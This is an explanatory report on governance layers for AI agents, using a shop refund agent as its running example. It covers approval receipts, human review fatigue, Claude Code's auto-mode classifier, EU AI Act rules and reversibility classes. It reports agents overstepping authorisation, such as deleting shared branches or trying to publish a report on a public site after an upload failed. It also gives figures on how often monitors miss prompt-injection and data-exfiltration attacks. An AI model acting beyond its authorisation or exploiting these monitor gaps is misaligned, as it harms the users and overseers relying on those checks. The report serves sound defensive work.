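A retry is the simplest way to save a task. If failures were independent, one retry would cut the failure rate of each check from one in a thousand to one in a million, and in 99.996% of tasks with 40 checks, every check would succeed by the second try. But assuming independence overstates the benefit of retries, just as it overstates the harm from outages. Trying again after a second gets past a lost network message but not a ten-minute outage, and if the decision point is overloaded, retries add to the load. Repeating the check does no harm, but the shop has to make sure it doesn't also resend the refund, which may pay the customer twice.

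A cached verdict is an earlier answer that the enforcement point stores and reuses. If stored verdicts covered 30 of the 40 checks, only 10 would depend on a live service, and about 99% of tasks would avoid an outage. The risk, which worried Saltzer and Schroeder, is that the authority behind the answer may have changed. The shop should never reuse a verdict on `issue_refund`, even when the rules stay the same, because the first $80 payment affects whether the second should be allowed. It could reasonably keep a verdict on `read_order` for five minutes, tied to one customer, one order and one version of the rules.

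In read-only mode, the agent can look things up, but the layer holds every action that changes something. The agent would tell the customer with the cracked kettle that the shop has found the order and that the refund will take longer. Tasks that need only information can still finish, while the rest are delayed. The enforcement point has to store the list of permitted reads because it can't get it from the decision point.

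An agent in read-only mode can still cause harm. If a stranger asks about order 4420, the agent's reply could reveal the customer's address, so the mode should cover only orders that belong to the person writing. Anything the agent reads during the outage also stays in the conversation after its email tool comes back. And although the agent can't issue a refund, it may still promise one that the rules will later block.

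### When stopping does harm

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `update_stock` for unopened goods that customers return. The agent refunds a returned kettle, but then the decision point crashes, so the layer refuses the stock update. The kettle is back in the warehouse, but the website still lists it as sold out. If the layer also refuses the confirmation email, the customer may write again and start a second refund. The agent has broken no rule, but the shop would have been better off if the outage had started before the refund or after the email.

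A system is in a safe state when it can be left unattended for a while without harm building up. The shop is in a safe state before the refund and again after the stock update and the email. It can create a third safe state in between by recording the missing step where staff will find it and can then finish or undo the task. The governance layer could also get verdicts on both steps before releasing the first, but the second verdict might be out of date by the time the agent needed it.

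Stopping can be unsafe for a robot, for example if its arm freezes while lifting a pan of boiling water. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a governance layer for robots that fails closed if it crashes, and they acknowledge that this may cause failures in time-critical work. For control loops that run in less than a millisecond, they would leave safety to the robot's controller or hardware interlocks, because consulting the layer could take too long.

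One governance layer for robots checks each action before it starts and monitors it as it runs. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause the robot, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. In one example, a robot fetches an object in a shared workspace. The layer lowers the robot's grip force and speed, pauses it when someone comes close, and lets it resume once they have left. Each skill also has a defined procedure for backing out, which for grasping means releasing the object and retracting the arm.

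The researchers tested the design in April 2026 on a simulated arm with a mobile base. They compared it with five alternatives, including their own versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard, two published designs that check actions only before they start. Each method went through 1,000 randomised trials. In half, the agent attempted an unauthorised action, and in the rest, a problem occurred during the action, such as excessive force or a person entering the workspace. A separate experiment tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

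| Method | Unauthorised actions stopped | Problems detected during the action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Qin and colleagues' layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

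The zeros follow from the designs, since a check that ends when the action begins can't respond to a person who walks in afterwards. The 61.3% also reflects the simulation's settings rather than the performance of a real sensor. The simulation determined at random whether the layer noticed a problem, using a sensitivity the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.9 for each of four environments, averaging 0.6. When they raised it to 1 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4%, but they didn't report how many false alarms this would cause. The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it watched for people in just one of the four environments.

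In the simulation, returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time. Some skills couldn't be reversed, and the success rate for the others was set at 88% to 92% per attempt. A designer therefore can't treat the previous position as the safe state for every action. A robot arm carrying a pan, for example, might instead need a surface within reach where it can set the pan down.

The system also has to be able to reach its safe state while the decision point is down, or the fault that makes a stop necessary will prevent the robot from stopping safely. The robot's controller should store the routine for setting down a load, and the shop's enforcement point should be able to save its note for staff without waiting for a decision.

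### Asking a person

When the layer escalates a $1,200 refund, it holds the call while a manager decides. *ESCALATE.md Specification* (2026), a small open format for approval rules, lists what the approval request should show: the action in plain English, the agent's reason for it, the estimated cost, whether it can be reversed, the alternatives considered, a session number for finding the logs, and a deadline.

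The agent's reason for an action can mislead a reviewer, because a model that a customer has misled will repeat the customer's story confidently as its own. Claude Code can use an automated reviewer instead of a person, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A manager can reasonably read the explanation, but should first see facts the shop's software has collected itself, such as the order total, earlier refunds, the card that will receive the money and the rule that caused the escalation.

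Approving one action also doesn't settle whether the earlier steps were acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a violation may have happened before the request reaches a reviewer, or that someone may have manipulated the agent into making that request through a series of harmless-looking steps. A reviewer who is given a full transcript of the agent's actions under time pressure may approve the request without reading it. The manager would learn more from a line such as "read two other customers' orders before this request."

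The layer must then apply the approval only to the action that the manager saw. If the software stores only "refund approved for order 4417", the agent could change the amount or the card after the approval, or use the approval twice. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format that prevents this. The paper is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit for discussion as a possible internet standard.

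The software writes the proposed call in a fixed form and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the call changes. The approver signs the hash with a private key that the agent doesn't have. The signature also covers a reference to the policy, a single-use number, the service that may accept the approval and the period for which the approval is valid. The refund service recomputes the hash from the call it has received before it pays. If the amount is now $1,250, the hashes differ and the service refuses to pay. The single-use number prevents a second refund on the same approval. An earlier version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), defines an action as narrowly as "one wire transfer to one beneficiary for one amount". It gives whoever proposes an action no authority to approve it, and lets a policy require several approvers.

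A matching hash shows that the call is the same, but the facts may have changed since it was approved. A manager may approve the refund at two o'clock, and a colleague may refund half of the order by hand at three. The layer should run the rules again just before it releases the money and treat the approval as one more input. The approval then satisfies the rule that required it but doesn't override other rules, such as one that refuses refunds larger than the amount left on the order.

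The validity period limits how much the facts can change while a request waits. If the shop allows four hours, the layer refuses the refund after that and ignores any later approval. *ESCALATE.md Specification* stops the agent entirely by default when nobody answers, but it also offers the option of automatically refusing only the single action. That option suits the shop better, because one absent manager would otherwise shut down support for every customer. The layer also has to notify the agent that the request has expired, or the agent may keep submitting the same refund and fill the manager's queue with duplicates.

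### How carefully people review

An approval is worth little if the reviewer hardly looked at the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts; Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans leave more room for disagreement than commands do, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people give more thought to an occasional large question than to a stream of small ones.

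In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

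The automated reviewer blocked nearly every command that the testers blocked, plus 800 that a tester had approved. A second check adds protection only when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, and the testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer had let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated reviewer alone.

Testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing at random, and people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

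The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, or less careful because they had no code or customers of their own to lose. A manager who has to justify a $1,200 refund has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Even so, a reviewer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the 89%.

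Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. This is a reason for the shop to escalate rarely, choosing cases partly by how hard the action is to reverse. It can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake request that they should reject, with no payment attached.

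### A classifier in the reviewer's place

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model decides whether Claude Code may take an action. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans. Ordinary permission rules still run first. Reading files and editing project files need no further check, but most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage decides only whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it and may allow it.

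Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of a code repository when someone asks it to "clean up old branches".

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
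|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Binding an approval to a hash avoids this error for actions that someone has expressly approved, because software compares the approved call with the proposed one without having to interpret intent.

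Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 15% of 40-call tasks would have at least one wrongful block, nearly four times the share that would hit an outage at 99.9% availability. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue after a refusal. The agent receives the refusal as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

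After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process. The limit matters because repeated attempts give the classifier more chances to be wrong. At a miss rate of 5.7%, at least one of three attempts to send data out would succeed about 16% of the time if the misses were independent. But ending the process can leave a task half-finished, so a company that runs agents overnight needs to plan for this as it would for an outage.

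In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks came from a set Anthropic had never had access to, so the changes are less likely to have merely fitted known examples.

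Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios in which a web page or other source contained hidden instructions, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But with no reviewer at all, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves deserve most of the credit. The same test gives a better idea of how much an automated reviewer can help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, a reduction of about two-thirds. (OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.)

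Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, objects to relying on such a reviewer at all, because AI-based protections against hidden instructions are non-deterministic. Willison would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. The published error rates support this view, since a security boundary should hold every time and the classifier misses 5.7% of artificial data leaks. Anthropic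 has added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, but the classifier still has to recognise which actions belong in it.

A sandbox, however, can't check whether a permitted action is what the user wanted, so the two approaches serve different purposes. Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement on switching the prompts off, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action with care. It recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Gusto also uses a separate proxy to limit the agent's permissions before the classifier is involved. At the health company Garner, an engineering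 manager keeps auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people.

### Safe stopping in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on stopping only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires that overseers be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on that output. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the shop's agent were high-risk, a button that ended its process between the refund and the stock update would interrupt it but might not leave it in a safe state.

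Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, in the Act's introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves its set boundaries. Neither requires a governance layer to fail closed. A provider could keep a standby decision point so that the agent can continue under supervision, which may be safer than stopping if the agent is a robot holding something.

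These requirements don't apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Earlier publications, including the March 2026 paper by Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026.

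The classification determines which date applies. Qin and colleagues place autonomous physical systems in the first category of Annex III, but that category covers biometrics. A robot would more likely come under the product rules, which have the later date. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under either annex. Covered companies have little technical detail to work from so far. By October 2026, only one of the European standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared, and it covers quality management.

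### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also published advice on AI agents. On January 22, 2026, Singapore launched a framework that recommends technical and non-technical measures for companies that deploy agents. Its digital ministry announced the framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, so some of its concerns don't apply to a shop with one agent.

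The NSA summarises the advice as deploying agents in stages, reassessing them as threats change, and maintaining clear accountability, monitoring and human oversight. The most useful part for a governance layer, quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, is that until security practices and tests mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". On that advice, the shop should accept some interrupted refunds during an outage rather than let unchecked ones through. It should also pay for a second decision point, because resilience includes keeping the service running. The shop could begin with an agent that only reads orders, then let it issue small refunds once staff have practised recovering from a failed one.

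## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Practice helps staff recover only from mistakes they can repair, and permission rules don't identify which mistakes those are. The shop's rules might let the agent delete a customer's record on request and email customers about their orders. Staff may be able to restore a wrongly deleted record from a backup, but they can't take back one customer's address once the agent has emailed it to another. The decision point would allow both calls, because its rules cover only whether the agent may act.

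### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for returning a system exactly to its earlier state. First, the system must have recorded that state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal, meaning the person or program whose access is in question, must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

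Suppose the agent deletes the record of the customer who bought the kettle. If the customer changed their address this morning, last night's backup fails the first condition because it has the old address. A complete backup that only the database administrator can open fails the second. An audit log might list every field of the record, but the agent may have no way to write them back.

The $80 refund fails the third condition because the payment company has acted on it and the customer has the money. The shop may be able to charge the $80 again, but this would only compensate for the refund, not undo it, because the customer's card statement would show both transactions.

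### The five classes and the shop's four tools

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for calls that nobody can reverse or make up for. The last column shows which classes the shop's tools fall into.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | `read_order` |
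| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | `delete_record` with a confirmed copy that the agent can write back |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | `issue_refund`, if the customer has agreed that the shop may recharge the card |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time | `issue_refund`, if staff would have to ask for the money back; `delete_record`, if only the administrator can restore it |
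| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Act only with explicit authorisation | `send_email` to a customer; `delete_record` with no copy |

Changes to access rights, login details or the availability of a service also belong in R3. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The class describes a call that works as requested, so it doesn't cover a refund tool that pays the wrong amount because of a bug.

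As the table shows, a tool's name doesn't determine its class. The arguments can change it too. If `delete_record` had a preview option that only listed what it would delete, a rule could place calls with `preview: true` in R0. Waghmare and Sufi's software uses the first such rule that matches and otherwise keeps the tool's ordinary class, so a call without the option would stay in R4. They advise writing these rules to recognise one narrow, safe form of a call. Checking that a call contains no dangerous words is less reliable, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something.

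A saved copy moves `delete_record` from R4 to R1 only if the shop's software confirms the copy before the deletion runs. If the disk for copies is full, the call goes back to R4 and waits for a person. If deleting a record also cancels the customer's open orders, a copy of the record alone doesn't justify R1, because it doesn't include the orders. The software checks that the shop has declared how to restore the record and has confirmed the copy, but the shop has to make the copy and restore from it. Waghmare and Sufi tested restoration on files, Git, databases and browsers, and some of the undo procedures failed.

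### Why an unknown tool counts as irreversible

Suppose the shop adds `issue_voucher` and writes a rule that allows it, but nobody considers how to cancel a voucher that a customer has already spent. A permission check would allow the call. Waghmare and Sufi's software would treat the tool as R4 because it has no assigned class, and refer the call to a person.

The layer also holds an action when it can't establish that somebody could undo it, which extends fail-closed design to a second kind of missing information. The drawbacks are similar, since every unclassified tool interrupts someone until staff classify it, and people who receive many prompts read them less carefully.

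In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe making the same choice in software they built at Amazon to run agents. A tool can reach files, networks or databases only through a fixed set of channels, each with a stated limit on how far its effects can be undone. The software classifies each tool by the channels it uses and treats any unlisted channel as irreversible. A developer may declare a tool's effects harder to undo than its channels suggest, but the system will not start if the developer declares them easier to undo.

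### What tools declare about themselves

Most agents don't run on software like that, so they depend on descriptions written by whoever made the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) chose cautious defaults. Programs should assume that a tool with no hints makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world, although the maintainers acknowledge that programs vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

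The hints are unverified, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. Under the protocol, programs should not trust a server's hints unless they have another reason to trust the server. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee. They also point out that hints, like rules about single calls, don't address the risk of combining tools. Data theft becomes possible when an agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out, and the shop's agent meets all three conditions.

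Even accurate hints leave out much of what the five classes record, including who could restore the earlier state, how long a copy lasts and what compensation would cost. Waghmare and Sufi measured the difference with a registry that gives each of 536 tools from 20 servers a class and a reason for it. They placed 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. They also found hints for 481 of the tools and converted those hints to classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches the outside world became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

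The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools, or 24.5%. The hints gave the more cautious class in 85 cases and the less cautious one in 33. All 13 tools that the registry placed in R2 were among the differences, because no combination of hints converts to "compensable". If a company asked for approval from R2 upwards, the choice of label would change the outcome for 61 tools. The hints would let 20 tools run that the registry would hold, and hold 41 that the registry would let run. (The hints came from the November 2025 version of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what the July 2026 version altered, mentions no change to them.)

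Ten tools have a read-only label of their own but are listed as irreversible in the registry, and nobody can tell which label is right without examining each tool. The 24.5% therefore can't be read as the share of tools with wrong hints. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI help and still call its entries drafts.

### The review that matched half the ratings

They then had Sufi review a sample of 150 tools from the registry. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious.

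The matches were very uneven across the classes:

| Registry class | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review mostly confirmed the labels at the two ends of the scale but disputed nearly every R1 label. Disagreement matters most there because R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking. Part of the disagreement comes from an unclear boundary. For example, a refund may cause the customer's bank to send a notification. The registry classifies only the change itself, but a reviewer who counts the notification as something an outsider has seen will choose a higher class.

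The overall match rate of 50.7% depends heavily on how the sample was chosen. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which make up most of the registry. Weighting each class by its size would raise the match rate to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the reviewer was one of the two authors and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, approved an AI's proposals in batches. Some of those proposals were wrong. One rated a browser search tool R0 even though the tool could write its results to a file.

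A perfect score in the same paper has a similar weakness. The software returned the expected class in all 738 checks of its argument rules, but the expected classes came from the rules themselves. The checks show that the software follows its rules, but they would not have caught a mistaken rule.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To test the classes as a control, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of agents from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All the recordings used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In 949 of the 2,158 runs, a tool result contained planted instructions, and the other 1,209 runs were ordinary. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given rule would have made the agent stop and ask a person.

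They compared a simple rule, which requires confirmation before every write and never before a read, with a guard that uses the classes and also records what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list, which was empty in the replay.

The planted instructions succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have held all 29 actions, and the read/write rule 18. In the ordinary runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts and the read/write rule 1,895. So the classes didn't reduce the number of prompts, though a company might have expected them to.

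The whole gain of 11 depends on how the guard treats web requests. Fetching a page sends a request to someone else's server, and the address can carry private data, so the guard counted web requests as a possible way for data to leak. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard held only 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases came from AgentDojo's Slack tasks. In the 456 retail runs, which are closest to the shop's work, both rules would have asked 776 times. An agent with no web access would probably gain little from this guard over a rule that asks before every write.

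The replay also can't show what would have happened after a real refusal. The attack might have ended, the agent might have tried something else, or a person might have approved the action anyway.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested saved copies in the replay. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a private copy, so they moved to R1 and no longer needed a prompt. Fourteen of the 15 were in runs with planted instructions. Staff could undo those edits, but only if they noticed them.

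### POLAR, which looks for a way back before acting

Waghmare and Sufi look up a class that somebody has declared. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software search for an action that would undo the proposed one, given the current state of the database. A person first writes down how each tool can be reversed, using five kinds of relation. Each has a score, in which `w` is the writer's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1:

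| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | `w` |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | `w` if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for this one, with some loss | `w × (1 − loss)` |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Suppose the shop writes that recharging a card compensates for a refund, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 for the inconvenience. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so the refund goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the refund. When the agent proposes several actions together, POLAR uses the lowest score, so a refund proposed with an email to the customer would score 0. POLAR reports which step caused the block, so staff have a specific entry to check. But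 it never runs the reversal it finds, and a high score doesn't prove that the reversal would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. In airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models scored lower, by as much as 0.24.

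The reason for the retail losses is clear from the list of blocked calls. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because its entries classify them as effects outside the system. Customers routinely make legitimate requests for both, and with those entries POLAR would block the return of the cracked kettle.

The airline gains may have little to do with searching for reversals. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. Their airline entries contain none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet one small model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that often changes the wrong booking may do better by changing fewer bookings. The task score doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls would have been harmful.

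### When the user changes their mind

An agent may also need to undo a step that was correct at the time. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks for a refund, then decides to take a replacement while the agent is working. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026), a theoretical paper, sorts actions by what such a change involves. An idempotent action, which in the paper means one that leaves the world unchanged, needs no undoing. A reversible action needs one exact undo. A compensable action has no exact undo, so some loss is unavoidable. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, the agent can't fully satisfy that request, however good its planning.

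They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility," and summarise a task's tools in one ratio:

```text
ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available
```

If the shop keeps a copy of each record that `delete_record` removes, two of its four tools qualify instead of one, and ρ rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The shop can therefore make its agent more flexible by improving a tool, without changing the model.

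Zhai and colleagues go further and infer that a task of `n` steps will contain, on average, at least `(1 − ρ) × n` steps with unavoidable costs. At a ρ of 0.5, that would be at least 10 of 20 steps. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that spends 18 of its 20 steps reading orders would have at most two such steps.

The theory also gives a rule for how far back to go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, compensates for what followed and plans again from there. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, the agent discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run with this rule, compared with 11.41 when it undid everything and started again. Another model scored the quality of the results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The tools were simulated,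 and every new request conflicted with the first compensable action the agent had taken.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class an email to an outsider as R4. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) in effect does the same, because it calls an action irreversible whenever the agent's software can't restore the earlier state on its own. The disagreement is about what counts as an acceptable result. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date but not a leaked address, so the shop would be safer classifying emails by their content. Zhai and colleagues do call a settled payment irreversible, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), which presents an undo screen for agents that operate ordinary apps. The screen marks the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't assume the undo button covers everything.

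### Severity is a separate question

A call can be impossible to undo and still do almost no harm. The shop can't take back an email saying "your refund is on its way", but it will rarely need to. A $1,200 refund and an $80 refund belong in the same class, although a mistake with the first costs fifteen times as much. Compensation may also come too late. If the shop charges a customer $1,200 by mistake and returns it a week later, the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

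Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rated risk separately from reversibility. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude made these judgements from limited context, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the shop can infer little about its own agent from the figure. In the kettle refund, for instance, one of the three calls is an email. Claude also rated the risk of each group of similar calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records changes nothing but averaged 4.4, among the highest ratings, while sending meeting reminders, which can't be undone, averaged 1.7.

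Asking a person only before high-severity calls isn't enough either. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, this rule would have reduced the prompts in ordinary runs to 1,087, but it held only 9 of the 29 attack actions.

The shop therefore has to consider both questions. If it applied the suggested policy for R4 literally, a person would have to authorise every confirmation email. Eisenach and colleagues avoid this by letting some irreversible actions run without review if a person has limited their reach in advance, for example by naming the websites an agent may contact. The shop could do the same by restricting `send_email` to the address on the order and a fixed confirmation text. A member of staff would still have to authorise any other email. The shop should fix the text as well as the address because, as Eisenach and colleagues warn, an approved destination doesn't make everything sent there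 acceptable.

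## Methods for undoing an agent's actions

Some wrong refunds and deletions will get through however carefully the shop limits its agent, so staff need a way to reverse them. Software can restore a saved state, let the agent work on a copy, hold effects back until the whole task succeeds, or take another action that offsets the first. All four methods need preparation before the agent acts, and none can recall an email once it has been sent.

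### Restoring a saved state

Before `delete_record` runs, the shop's software can copy the customer's record and any orders that the deletion would cancel. If the deletion was a mistake, the software can write them back. This method works only on systems that the shop can write to. Restoring Monday's customer database doesn't bring back money that the payment company sent on Tuesday, and it may erase changes that other people have made since Monday.

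Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply this method to faults in cloud services. STRATUS uses one agent to detect a fault, another to diagnose it, a third to repair it and a fourth, the undo agent, to reverse repairs that make things worse. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system, and never at the same time. STRATUS records the system's state before each repair, lets the repair agent run at most 20 commands, and then applies this rule:

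```text
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements + w3 × unhealthy machines

severity after ≤ severity before:  keep the repair
otherwise:                         undo it
```

The weights `w1` to `w3` are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. In one example, the repair agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version of its software and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent reverses the changes and severity returns to 15. During a successful upgrade, severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade.

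Chen and colleagues call the rule transactional no-regression. They prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, because each repair either leaves it no higher than before or is undone. The proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent changes the system meanwhile. The guarantee applies only between repairs, not while one is running. During the successful upgrade, severity still reached 22, and users could have noticed. The rule also misses harm that the formula leaves out, so a repair that exposed a password would pass if it triggered no alert.

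Programmers define how to undo each action. The undo agent works back through a list of recorded changes, newest first, without making judgements of its own. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes keep a description of how the system should look and adjust the system to match it, so the agent can often undo a change just by restoring the old description. STRATUS refuses an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo remains difficult where an application has its own data or interacts with outside systems.

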